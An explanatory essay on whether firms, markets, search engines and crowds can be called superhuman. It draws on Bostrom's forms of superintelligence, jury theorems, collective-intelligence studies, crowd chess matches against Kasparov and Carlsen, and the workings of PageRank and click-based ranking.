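# Superhuman capability without an agent: firms, markets, search engines and groups of AI systems

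## What does it mean to call a firm or a search engine superhuman?

A firm is an organisation of people who produce goods or services under common direction. A search engine is a computer system that finds web pages to match a user's query. Both do things that no single person could. A large electronics company can design a smartphone, which takes chip design, radio engineering, optics and software, and nobody knows all of those well enough to do it alone. A search engine picks a handful of relevant pages out of billions in under a second, while a person reading one page a minute would need thousands of years to read them all. Company law developed as a way to pool money and limit risk, and search engines were built to help people find documents. Nobody built either of them as a mind. Some writers still call such systems superhuman, or even describe them as artificial intelligences that have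 been around for centuries. Others think this uses the words so broadly that they mean very little.

Calling a firm or a search engine superhuman can amount to any of three claims. The first, and least disputed, is that collectives outdo individuals. The second is that great capability can arise without anyone planning or noticing it. Someone who accepts the first claim can still deny this one, since investors, managers and engineers plan a good deal of what a firm does. The third is that capability can need governing even with no agent behind it. Someone who accepts the first two can still reject this, holding that only systems with aims of their own are dangerous and that lawmakers therefore need not worry about capability as such. Road traffic is a familiar example of the third claim. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk from 2017, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross attributed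 about one and a quarter million deaths a year to the car and the industries around it. Every driver is an agent, but no driver chose that total, and governments set speed limits without assuming that traffic has aims of its own.

Capability here means what a system can reliably get done, whatever goes on inside it. A pocket calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers, so it has that capability whether or not it understands arithmetic. An agent is a system that chooses its actions for the outcomes they bring and would choose differently if the outcomes changed. A commuter who takes another road after hearing that a bridge is closed is an agent. Rainwater also flows around obstacles, but it is not an agent, because it would run downhill in the same way even if its new course flooded a village.

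A collective system consists of many people, programs or both, which together produce something that none of them produces alone. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of a hospital, which can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person who works there. A separate question is whether the hospital is itself an agent, as well as its staff. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal tests for this.

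Even the claim about performance can mean several things. In another of AI Impacts' examples, ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. This increases only the volume of care, since each patient gets what a single therapist could have given. The hospital also offers a wider range of care, because its surgeons and radiographers have different skills. Neither example shows a group having an idea that none of its members could have had, which is what many people take "superhuman" to mean.

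### Fast, numerous or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew these distinctions more carefully in *Superintelligence* (2014), and many later writers have borrowed his terms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he describes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world would seem slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It is especially good at tasks whose parts can be done at the same time, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

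A mind that runs fast enough looks brilliant from outside, so speed is easy to confuse with quality. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished the two in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Vinge thought the difference between a faster mind and a better one was profound, and called the first "weak" superhumanity and the second "strong" superhumanity.

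On some tasks, adding people helps less than making one person faster. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups also lose time communicating. In the long run, the difference between a faster mind, a larger group and a better mind matters less, because each could lead to the others. A large enough group of engineers might build a faster mind, and a faster mind might design a better one. Bostrom therefore distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do indirectly, and holds that all three forms may be able to achieve the same things indirectly.

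Firms fit the collective form best. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, applies Bostrom's scheme to firms and finds that they do very well at work that managers can divide into tasks one person can do, such as designing the smartphone or selling coffee in thousands of places at once. They lack speed superintelligence, because no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute. The site argues that they also lack quality superintelligence, because ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed if they had been given Einstein's task of inventing general relativity for the first time.

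The example of the physicists is a plausible guess about an experiment that nobody can run. It also depends on the physicists being average, since a firm that hired Einstein would have had general relativity too. The example supports the narrower point that adding ordinary members does not reliably produce what one exceptional member can, so a firm is about as good as its best employee on problems that cannot be divided.

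Slowness is a more general limit. If somebody steals chewing gum from a shop run by the American retailer Target, an employee can step in at once, but *Superintelligence 5* observes that the company as a whole does no new problem-solving at that moment. Any intelligence it applies to the theft went into its procedures, staffing and incentives beforehand, perhaps over months or years. A firm can therefore be much better than a person at working out how to run ten thousand shops without being any better at deciding what to do in the next ten seconds.

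### Two bars

Writers also disagree about whom a system must outperform to count as superhuman. The older standard, the individual bar, compares it with the best single person. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills.

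Bostrom recognized that companies and the scientific community might seem to qualify as superintelligent, but he excluded them because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a human brain in many fields. For instance, one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The first reason concerns what kind of thing a company is, not how much it can do. The second does concern capability, but it rules companies out only because Bostrom requires superiority in practically every field. Compared task by task, large firms routinely outperform individuals.

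By 2014 Bostrom had set a different threshold for groups. To count as a collective superintelligence, a system must vastly outperform any existing thinking system, including any current collective, across many very general domains. Bostrom tied this threshold to the early twenty-first century and said that present-day humanity might come close to superintelligence if the baseline were the Pleistocene, the age of the ice sheets and the first humans. Setting a higher standard for groups is somewhat awkward. If a level of ability matters because of what a system could do with it, that level should matter whether one mind reaches it or a million do together.

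*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, offers a standard that treats individuals and groups alike. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as able as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The paper sets the bar for ASI this high partly because a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and the definition should not depend on whether those copies count as one system or many. Under this standard, called the organisation bar, a system is superhuman only if it outdoes the best large, well-coordinated group of people.

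"The best group" needs a precise definition, because people with better tools can do more. Genewein and colleagues point out that without some limit the standard would be self-defeating, since humans with enough time could build an ASI and let it solve the problem for them. They therefore require an ASI to reliably outperform at least tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated culture of 2010, including textbooks and education. For a group of 20,000, that is 200,000 years of expert work. The ASI should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, so it would have about a year.

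They considered a stricter definition, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected it partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would not have to direct such a system towards results they find useful.

A firm of humans easily passes the individual bar on the tasks it exists to do, but it cannot pass the organisation bar, even with growth or better management. The organisation bar is the best that a group recruited from the whole human population could achieve, whether through its most gifted member or through a team of the ideal size. A firm is drawn from the same population and is usually less well coordinated, so it could at most match that group. Newer tools complicate this slightly, because a company today has software that nobody had in 2010 and might well beat the experts of 2010 on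 some problems. To qualify, however, it would have to beat them on virtually all problems.

The reasoning also does not extend to an organisation in which programs do the work. Genewein and colleagues name large collectives of AI agents (AI models that use tools to pursue a task over many steps) as one of four possible routes from AGI to ASI. Other researchers have suggested that AGI itself could arise from a network of agents, none of which has general ability alone. They call this patchwork AGI.

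Search engines fall short for other reasons. They do one kind of thing, and Genewein and colleagues exclude narrow systems, however good they are. Their exclusions include AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Search engines also already existed in 2010, so the experts in the comparison would have access to them. However, a search engine finds documents much faster than a single person using a library.

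Much of the dispute over superhuman firms is therefore about which bar is meant. Two people can agree on every fact about a large retailer and still disagree on whether to call it superhuman, because one compares it with a single customer or employee and the other with humanity as a whole. The choice of bar also matters in practice. A system that passes only the individual bar may overwhelm a person, but courts, regulators and rival firms are collectives too and can hope to match it. No human institution could count on matching a system that passed the organisation bar.

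### From waking networks to slow AI

The idea that such a system might already exist, or might appear without an inventor, is older than the current AI industry. In 1993 Vinge suggested that one of several ways greater-than-human intelligence might arrive was for large computer networks, together with their users, to "wake up". Vinge thought the decisive event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved, and that people who improved networks and interfaces mostly did not realise they were amplifying intelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book considered whether the internet could become a single mind and, in a passage quoted on organism.earth, called it at least conceivable that a web-based system lacking one crucial ingredient could suddenly become superintelligent when that ingredient arrived. In a 2017 talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross dismissed the prospect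 of a waking machine as religion in disguise and dated the invention of artificial intelligence to somewhere between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee. Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs: they have goals and a life cycle, they replace their human parts much as a body replaces its cells, and whatever they sell, they must bring in revenue or die. The comparison caught on. Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017) endorsed it and counted the writer Ted Chiang among those who shared it, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* commended it to economists, and Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, later compared markets and bureaucracies with machines in a similar way. But Vinge was writing about ability, while Stross was writing mainly about goals. A corporation could pursue revenue as single-mindedly as Stross describes and still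 be bad at it, so the label "slow AI" does not settle how much a firm can do that its members cannot.

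## How can a firm do what nobody in it can, and where does it fall short?

A firm can do things that none of its members can because they learn different things, make many attempts at once and pool their judgements, and because the prices they pay and charge reflect what people they have never met know. Each of these helps a lot with some tasks and almost not at all with others, so two people can reach opposite conclusions about how clever the same company is.

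### Dividing the work

Specialisation is the simplest way for a firm to do what nobody in it can. Suppose that designing an airliner takes expertise in engines, aerodynamics, structures and electronics, and that each subject takes ten years to master. One person would spend forty years learning before starting on the design, while four people could start after ten. Real aircraft need far more than four specialities. The AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article for Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. He writes that Boeing can probably design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could.

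Specialisation widens the range of things a firm can do without making it better at each part. Adding an aerodynamicist to the team doesn't improve the engine, which is still only as good as the engine specialists can make it.

The parts have to fit together, and somebody has to find out whether they do. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) compare two ways of organising this. If each of n units deals directly with every other, there are n(n − 1) links, counting each direction separately. If they all deal with a head office instead, there are only n. For 50 units, a head office reduces the number of links from 2,450 to 50, which is a good reason to have one. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that even if every relevant fact about a medium-sized business reached the head office, no human brain could consider them all. Managers therefore work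 from summaries, and their decisions don't take into account whatever the summaries leave out.

Some work also has to happen in sequence, because each step needs the result of the one before. If this is true of a tenth of a project and the rest divides perfectly, ten people will finish about 5.3 times as fast as one person, and a hundred people about 9.2 times as fast. No team, however large, can be more than ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. These figures leave out the time people spend talking to each other, so the real gains would be smaller.

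### Making many attempts

A firm can also put many people on the same problem and keep whichever answer works. If n independent attempts each have a chance q of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With 10,000 attempts and a one-in-a-thousand chance for each, success is nearly certain. If the chance is one in a million, the same 10,000 attempts produce a success only about 1% of the time, and the firm would need roughly 700,000 attempts to have an even chance. If no member could ever have the idea, q is zero and more attempts do not help.

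Answers to many problems vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. Suppose each person offers one independent idea, and the quality of these ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The best idea from 10 people will then score about 123 on average, from 100 people about 138, from 1,000 about 149 and from 10,000 about 158. Going from 1,000 people to 10,000 therefore adds only about nine points.

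All of this assumes that a firm's decision-makers can recognise the best answer. That is easy for a chemist who tests thousands of compounds on a bacterium and can see in which dishes it has stopped growing. It is much harder for engineers choosing a rocket design, because test launches are expensive and spotting a flaw on paper takes much the same skill as designing a sound rocket. A good answer can also look wrong. During AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a commentator took one of the program's best moves for a mistake. If a committee of strong human players had been choosing the moves and one of them had suggested that one, the others would probably have talked them out of it.

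### Majority votes and shared mistakes

When nobody can recognise the right answer on sight, a group can still vote. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that choose between two options by majority vote. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes this theorem as the first and simplest of a family.

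If three people are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little better than any of the three. With 101 people the figure is about 98%, although each person is still right only 60% of the time. The theorem also works in reverse. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 will be right about 2% of the time.

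A group's accuracy is limited when its members don't judge independently. Colleagues read the same reports, went to the same universities and listen to the same boss. Suppose that on three questions in ten, every member copies a single source that is right 60% of the time, and that they judge the other seven independently. On the copied questions, the group is only as accurate as the source. Even a group of unlimited size that gets all the other questions right would be right only 88% of the time overall (0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 60%).

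| Group size | All judgements independent | One shared source on three questions in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 63% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 87% |
| Unlimited | approaches 100% | approaches 88% |

A group of 101 in the right-hand column would gain almost nothing from new members. It would gain much more from a better source, since raising the source's accuracy from 60% to 80% would raise the ceiling from 88% to 94%. A company may therefore improve its decisions more by getting one good set of figures, or by including a few people who do not rely on the usual figures, than by holding a larger meeting.

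Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) blame the independence premise for the misleading conclusion that huge crowds are infallible. They prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) add that voters' independence is in basic tension with their competence. Training and shared evidence make people more accurate but also lead them to make the same mistakes, as when a firm hires only graduates of the best course in its field.

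### Prices

Unlike voting, which requires everyone to consider the same question, markets can combine the knowledge of people who have never heard of each other's problems. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. For example, one person knows that a lorry is about to make a journey half empty, and another knows of surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply.

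Hayek argued that prices pass on the part of this knowledge that other people need. In his example, if a source of tin fails, the price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin or switch to something else. They can do this without knowing that a mine has closed, and without the miners knowing who has changed a recipe for solder. Nobody in the system could have worked out the new pattern of use. But a price reflects only what buyers and sellers act on. If a mine poisons a river and nobody makes its owners pay for the damage, the price of tin stays the same.

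Inside a firm, managers mostly give orders instead of setting prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a model with two local managers and a headquarters to ask when this is worthwhile. They call the gain from joint direction λ: if λ is 2, a manager's effort is worth twice as much when headquarters directs both managers' assets together. They call the share of the value that a manager could realise alone α. Central ownership is certain to do better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If managers could realise a fifth of the value alone, for instance, joint direction would have to make their effort more than 1.6 times as productive. (Central ownership can win below this threshold too, but the model does not guarantee it.)

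The result reverses when the local manager cannot pass on the important knowledge. A café manager who owns the ovens has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat than one who does not. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to weaken Hayek's argument by turning such knowledge into data that a head office can use. They give the example of Walmart, whose analysts can learn from till records which ice cream their customers are loyal to, which once only the shopkeeper knew. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. If they are right, shared error becomes more of a problem, because a central system can make the same mistake in every shop, while shopkeepers deciding separately make different ones.

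### Are some groups cleverer than others?

This arithmetic leaves out how well people work together. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tried to measure this in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this general intelligence. The researchers asked whether groups have a similar factor.

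Researchers tested 699 people in 192 groups of two to five. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and bargaining over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. Each group then played draughts (checkers) against a computer. Its c score predicted the result fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Neither the average intelligence of its members nor the intelligence of its cleverest member predicted the result to a statistically significant degree. A second study of 152 groups, which ended with an architectural design task, had similar results.

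Groups with a high c had members who were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. They also shared the talking more equally. They included more women, largely because women did better on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025), a study of pairs, warns that people often score near the maximum on the eyes test, so it may be poor at telling them apart.

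Other psychologists doubt that c exists. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-analysed six samples and concluded that the data did not support a general factor. Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018). *High-performing teams* reports that Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran their own experiments and found that members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. That would make c little more than a measure of members' individual intelligence.

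Two reviews from 2021 did not settle the matter. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for c. In its data, the way a group worked together predicted c better than its members' skill did. But Woolley and one of her co-authors on the original paper also co-wrote this review. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) looked at 19 samples and found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or wholly failed. Across eight samples, c had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on a later task, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation. The correlation for members' average IQ was only 0.06, but earlier reviews of other studies of group performance had put it at 0.28. About 80% of the studies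 in *g versus c* were too small to detect such effects reliably.

The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. Rowe and colleagues found that scores correlated most strongly across tasks taken from established IQ tests, and hardly at all in some studies that used brainstorming, choosing between college applicants and planning a shopping trip. A group that is good at puzzles may be ordinary at open-ended work, which is most of what managers do.

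Even if c is real, it is little evidence that groups are superhuman, because the experiments compared small groups with each other and not with the best person available. At most, the results suggest that two firms with equally able staff could perform very differently because of how the staff work together.

### The world against a champion

Chess allows a more direct comparison between a crowd and the best single person. It is also a hard test for a crowd, because each move depends on the one before, so the members cannot divide a game into parts.

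In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, began an internet game against anyone who wanted to vote. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. Kasparov played white and moved every 48 hours. The voters had 24 hours to choose each reply, with advice from four coaches aged 14 to 19, and the move with the most votes was played. After four months and 62 moves, 51% of the voters voted to resign.

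Yudkowsky cites this defeat on Arbital as a sign that having many players does not help much in such games. Nielsen draws the opposite lesson in *Kasparov versus the World*. None of the coaches was close to Kasparov's level, and the average voter was far below it, yet Kasparov said he had put more energy into this game than into any other in his career and often could not tell who was winning. Nielsen gives much of the credit to one of the coaches, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush. She read the World's discussion forum, wrote to stronger players and kept a public tree of possible moves and replies, so people did not waste time on lines others had already refuted. The World played her recommendation on every move from 10 to 50. In an earlier game, a crowd without this kind of organisation had lost easily to the former champion Anatoly Karpov.

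*The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) describes the game from inside the World team. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move, but 90 to 95% of them saw only the coaches' suggestions, and a core of 10 to 20 people did most of the serious unofficial analysis. The voting started to go wrong at move 51, when an inferior move narrowly beat the one the team favoured and some people boasted that they had stuffed the ballot. Microsoft said this was impossible, so Martin Sims, a team member, showed that he could supply 5% of a vote by himself. On the next move, the voters rejected the forum's choice again. Analysis after the game suggested that the World could still have drawn at move 54, but it chose a losing move. Then an email failure delayed Krush's recommendation for move 58, and the voters picked a move that the analysts already knew would lose quickly. So on at least three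 moves, the group had found a better move than the one it played.

Kasparov had advisers and a strong chess program, and he could read the World's discussion. The slow pace helped the World. One chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay argued that weaker players do far better when they have a day for each move and can look things up. He guessed that three ordinary grandmasters working together at that pace would be favourites against Kasparov. If he was right, the other 58,000 people added little to the World's play.

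The crowd did better in 2025, when it drew with the Norwegian grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. KUNR's *Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown* (2025) reports that Carlsen began the game against the World on 4 April, playing white, with 24 hours a move for each side. The World had five coaches and chose its moves by popular vote. They played Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are of little use. After 32 moves the World forced the draw by repeating the position three times. TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, published by the organiser, Chess.com, reports that the players cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 a move.

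The game nearly ended much sooner. On move five, 35% of the voters chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece, and it failed by only 700 votes. A crowd's bad votes usually do little harm because they are scattered. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so if half the voters choose at random, each bad move gets less than 2% of the vote and the informed half decides. Bad votes become dangerous when many people make the same mistake, as they did on move five.

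Neither crowd beat the champion it played, and one loss and one draw are not much evidence. In the drawn game, voters at home could easily have consulted chess programs, which are now far stronger than any human. If the draw was mostly the crowd's own work, it shows that 143,000 people with good coaches and plenty of time can play about as well as the best person in the world. Carlsen said that after the opening they did not give him "a single chance".

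### Are institutions artificial intelligences?

Some writers class institutions with AI on the basis of their capabilities alone. *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022) argues that people invented all three to process information faster, more accurately and in larger quantities than a human mind can. Each does this by reducing the world to a few standard inputs: bits for machines, prices for markets and entries on forms for bureaucracies. Each then searches those inputs for patterns without identifying their causes. Danzig compares this with the work of the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who found that planets move in ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained why.

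The same reduction explains what these systems do badly. A tax office can handle millions of returns because every return has the same boxes, but it copes badly with a person whose situation does not fit those boxes. Danzig accepts that senior officials can add the kind of thinking that the forms leave out. He also held that only humans could yet understand causes. That judgement about the machine learning of 2022 is now badly out of date, but his account of markets and forms does not depend on it.

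In a November 2025 talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because all of them have capabilities that individuals lack. One of Weyl's examples is Kaizen, the Japanese system of continual improvement in factories. No car worker can learn everything about making a car, so managers have to choose which facts about the wider process each worker most needs. Workers who got the right facts were better at improving their own step. Weyl also emphasises common knowledge, meaning things that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, everybody can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody acts on it until a child's laughter makes it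 common knowledge.

These examples show how organisation adds ability, but they set a low bar for superintelligence. Two people carrying a piano also have a capability that neither has alone, so a group can pass Weyl's test without meeting even the individual bar.

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital, much as AISafety.info does, that corporations are superhuman only at work that many people can do in parallel. In his example, a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have done little better than let its strongest player choose the moves, so it would have lost to the world champion. He thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually "strategically dumber than their smartest employee" and often seem to be worse strategists than their own chief executives.

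Yudkowsky adds that nobody knows how to combine people's strategic judgement. Forecasts can be partly combined through a prediction market, in which people bet on future events and the odds serve as the group's estimate. Very few companies run one internally, and he suspects this is because the results often embarrass overconfident managers. A company also cannot redesign its employees' brains, which limits the ways it can make itself cleverer.

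Danzig and Weyl have the stronger argument on aircraft, drug screening and the supply of tin, because these tasks divide into parts, have answers that people can check, or depend on knowledge spread among many people. The Go example supports Yudkowsky, and the chess games do too, though less clearly. The World lost to Kasparov, but it seems to have played better than any of its coaches would have played alone, because Krush and the others gave it a way to check and keep good ideas. A group can therefore gain some skill beyond that of its individual members, and not only a wider range of abilities, when it has a reliable way to sort good ideas from bad.

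Corporate strategy is harder to judge. Yudkowsky offers no data for the claim that firms are duller than their best employee, and hindsight may make it look truer than it is. In a company of 100,000 people, somebody will have opposed almost any decision that turned out badly, and some of those people will have been right by luck. A fair test would have to identify the best strategist in advance and compare that person's choices with the company's over many decisions. If nobody can identify that person in advance, the firm has the same weakness it had with rocket designs, because someone in it may already have the best idea without the firm being able to recognise it.

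Versatility is also in dispute. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many organisations are already more intelligent than any human. It quotes the AI-risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who objected, much as Bostrom did in 1998, that no organisation is as good as people at everything, including music. Muehlhauser added that organisations depend on brains that have to fit inside skulls. The post replies that an oil company's inability to write music is irrelevant if it has no use for music. This is a reasonable view of intelligence, but it would also make a pocket calculator highly intelligent, since a calculator has no use for music either.

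The post's answer about skulls is stronger, because it counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, and computers can fill a warehouse. Yudkowsky's claim that a company cannot think faster than its staff, or play Go better than its best player, holds only if the company consists entirely of people. A company that owned a copy of AlphaGo could have beaten the world champion without employing anyone who played Go well.

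## How does a search engine get abilities that no person has?

A search engine owes much of its apparent judgement to the people who write and link web pages and the people who type in queries and click on results. Few of them would say they were working together. The engine's computers collect and combine what they do on a scale that no office of clerks could match.

### Crawling and indexing

Google describes its search engine as working in three stages: crawling, indexing and serving results. Crawling is needed because there is no central list of web pages. Programs called crawlers download pages already on Google's list, pick out the links and add any new addresses to the list. A crawler can find a new blog post, for example, through a link on the blog's category page. Site owners can also submit their pages, but Google finds the vast majority of pages through crawling.

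Indexing software then works out what each page is about, groups near-identical pages and picks one to represent each group. Some pages are left out of the index because their quality is poor or their owners asked for them to be excluded. Google engineer Pandu Nayak said in court testimony, covered by the trade publication Search Engine Land, that the size of an index isn't all that matters, partly because so much of the web is duplicated.

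Google's founders, Brin and Page (1998), describe in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine* how their first index worked when Google was still a Stanford research project. The software first recorded which words appeared on each page, where they appeared, roughly how large the type was and whether it was in capitals. It then re-sorted these records by word, like the index at the back of a book. Because the pages are indexed beforehand, an engine built this way can answer the query "bicycle repair" quickly by taking the list of pages for "bicycle" and the list for "repair" and keeping the pages that are on both.

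The prototype also filed the words of each link under the page the link pointed to, because other people often describe a page better than its author does. It collected more than 259 million of these descriptions from its 24 million pages. It could return a page it had never visited, or even one that had never existed, if people had linked to it.

### Ranking by links

Finding matching pages is easier than choosing which to show first. Brin and Page observed that the number of pages had grown enormously, while people were still willing to look at only the first few tens of results. Junk results often crowded out the ones people wanted. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial search engines listed itself in the top ten results for a search on its own name.

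Their remedy was PageRank, which treats a link as a recommendation. A recommendation counts for more if it comes from a page that is itself highly recommended, and for less if that page recommends many others. The score of a page A is

PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

Here N is the number of pages on the web, T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, and C(T) is the number of links going out of page T. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. (The 1998 paper prints the first term as 1 − d, which makes the scores add up to N. Dividing by N makes them add up to one, as the paper says they should.)

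Brin and Page explain the score with an imaginary "random surfer". With d at 0.85, the surfer follows a random link on the current page 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there.

Suppose the web has three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Every page gets 0.15/3, or 0.05, from bored surfers. The rest comes from links:

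- PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)
- PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2
- PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × (PR(A)/2 + PR(B))

Each score depends on the others, so the computer starts with equal scores and applies the formulas repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
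| Settled | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

C comes first because it receives half of what A passes on and everything that B passes on. A and B each have only one incoming link, but A's comes from C, which doesn't link to anything else. B comes last because it gets only half of what A passes on.

In this example, the order C, A, B follows from four links between the pages, which their authors made to help their own readers. Nobody ranked the pages, and no author needed to know that all three existed. Hayek's tin price works in a similar way. But PageRank only adds up recommendations, so if the authors had bad taste, the ranking would be bad too.

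Google has added a great deal to its search engine since 1998. The engine now combines more than 100 raw signals, and PageRank is still one factor in its measure of a page's quality, according to notes from the US antitrust case against Google, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025).

### Learning from clicks

Clicks come from everyone who searches, while links come from people who publish web pages, so there are far more clicks than links. In slides for a 2016 staff meeting, which later became a trial exhibit, Google (2023) wrote, "We do not understand documents. We fake it." According to the slides, beyond some basic checks, the engine relied on how people reacted to a page and treated it as good if they reacted well. Each search therefore drew on billions of earlier reactions and added a few more that later searches could use.

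Turning clicks into judgements takes some care. In another internal presentation, Google (2023) describes starting with a small set of results already marked as good or bad. Engineers look at what users do with each kind and then look for the same patterns elsewhere. The patterns are only statistical. For example, when someone clicks on three results, the query was probably hard and all three disappointed.

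Clicks also depend on position, because people click more on whatever the engine puts at the top. Nayak described an early signal that compared how often people saw a link with how often they clicked on it. This signal would have kept the top result in place even if the second was better, so a Google engineer corrected for the effect of position. Nayak also said that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because they are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to what helps users.

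Sources disagree about how many clicks a search engine needs. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) restated its earlier finding that Google's exclusive deals with phone and browser makers had denied rivals the volume of queries they needed to compete. Nayak said that Google had trained one of its main machine-learning signals on a sample from a single month, and that even a few hundred queries with their results would let a competitor approximate some signals. Google was resisting an order to share data at the time, so it had a reason to stress how easily rivals could copy it. The two claims are compatible, because a rival that copies Google's results is indirectly using the judgements of Google's users.

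### What the engine does better than people, and what it lacks

A search engine outdoes any person in coverage, speed and recall. Its index also keeps pages that nobody has asked about for years. (In information retrieval, "recall" also has a technical meaning, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. Brin and Page were willing to sacrifice some of this to get better results at the top.)

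The search engine is much worse at telling whether a page is true. Nayak recalled press accounts that the top result for "did the Holocaust occur" once came from a Holocaust denier. A historian with one shelf of books would have done better. People noticed the mistake and decided what counted as reliable, and Google's engineers changed the ranking to put reliable pages first. The engine is also weak where it has few human reactions to learn from. Google admitted in the 2016 slides that it looked stupid when a page was new, had recently changed or seldom appeared in results.

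A traditional search engine does not make plans either, so the user has to decide what to do with the results. It can list pages about visas, flights and hotels, but the traveller has to notice that the visa will take six weeks and that they should wait to book the flight. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system could still count as an agent.

### Pages written for the ranking

Links and clicks are measurable proxies for how useful a page is. Once a high ranking brings in money, publishers have a reason to get more links and clicks without improving the page.

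In the three-page web, the owner of B can easily raise B's score from 0.215 to 0.257 by replacing its link to C with one to A. The new link raises A's score, and A passes half of its recommendation back to B. C's score falls from 0.397 to 0.257. Readers of B gain nothing and may lose a useful link.

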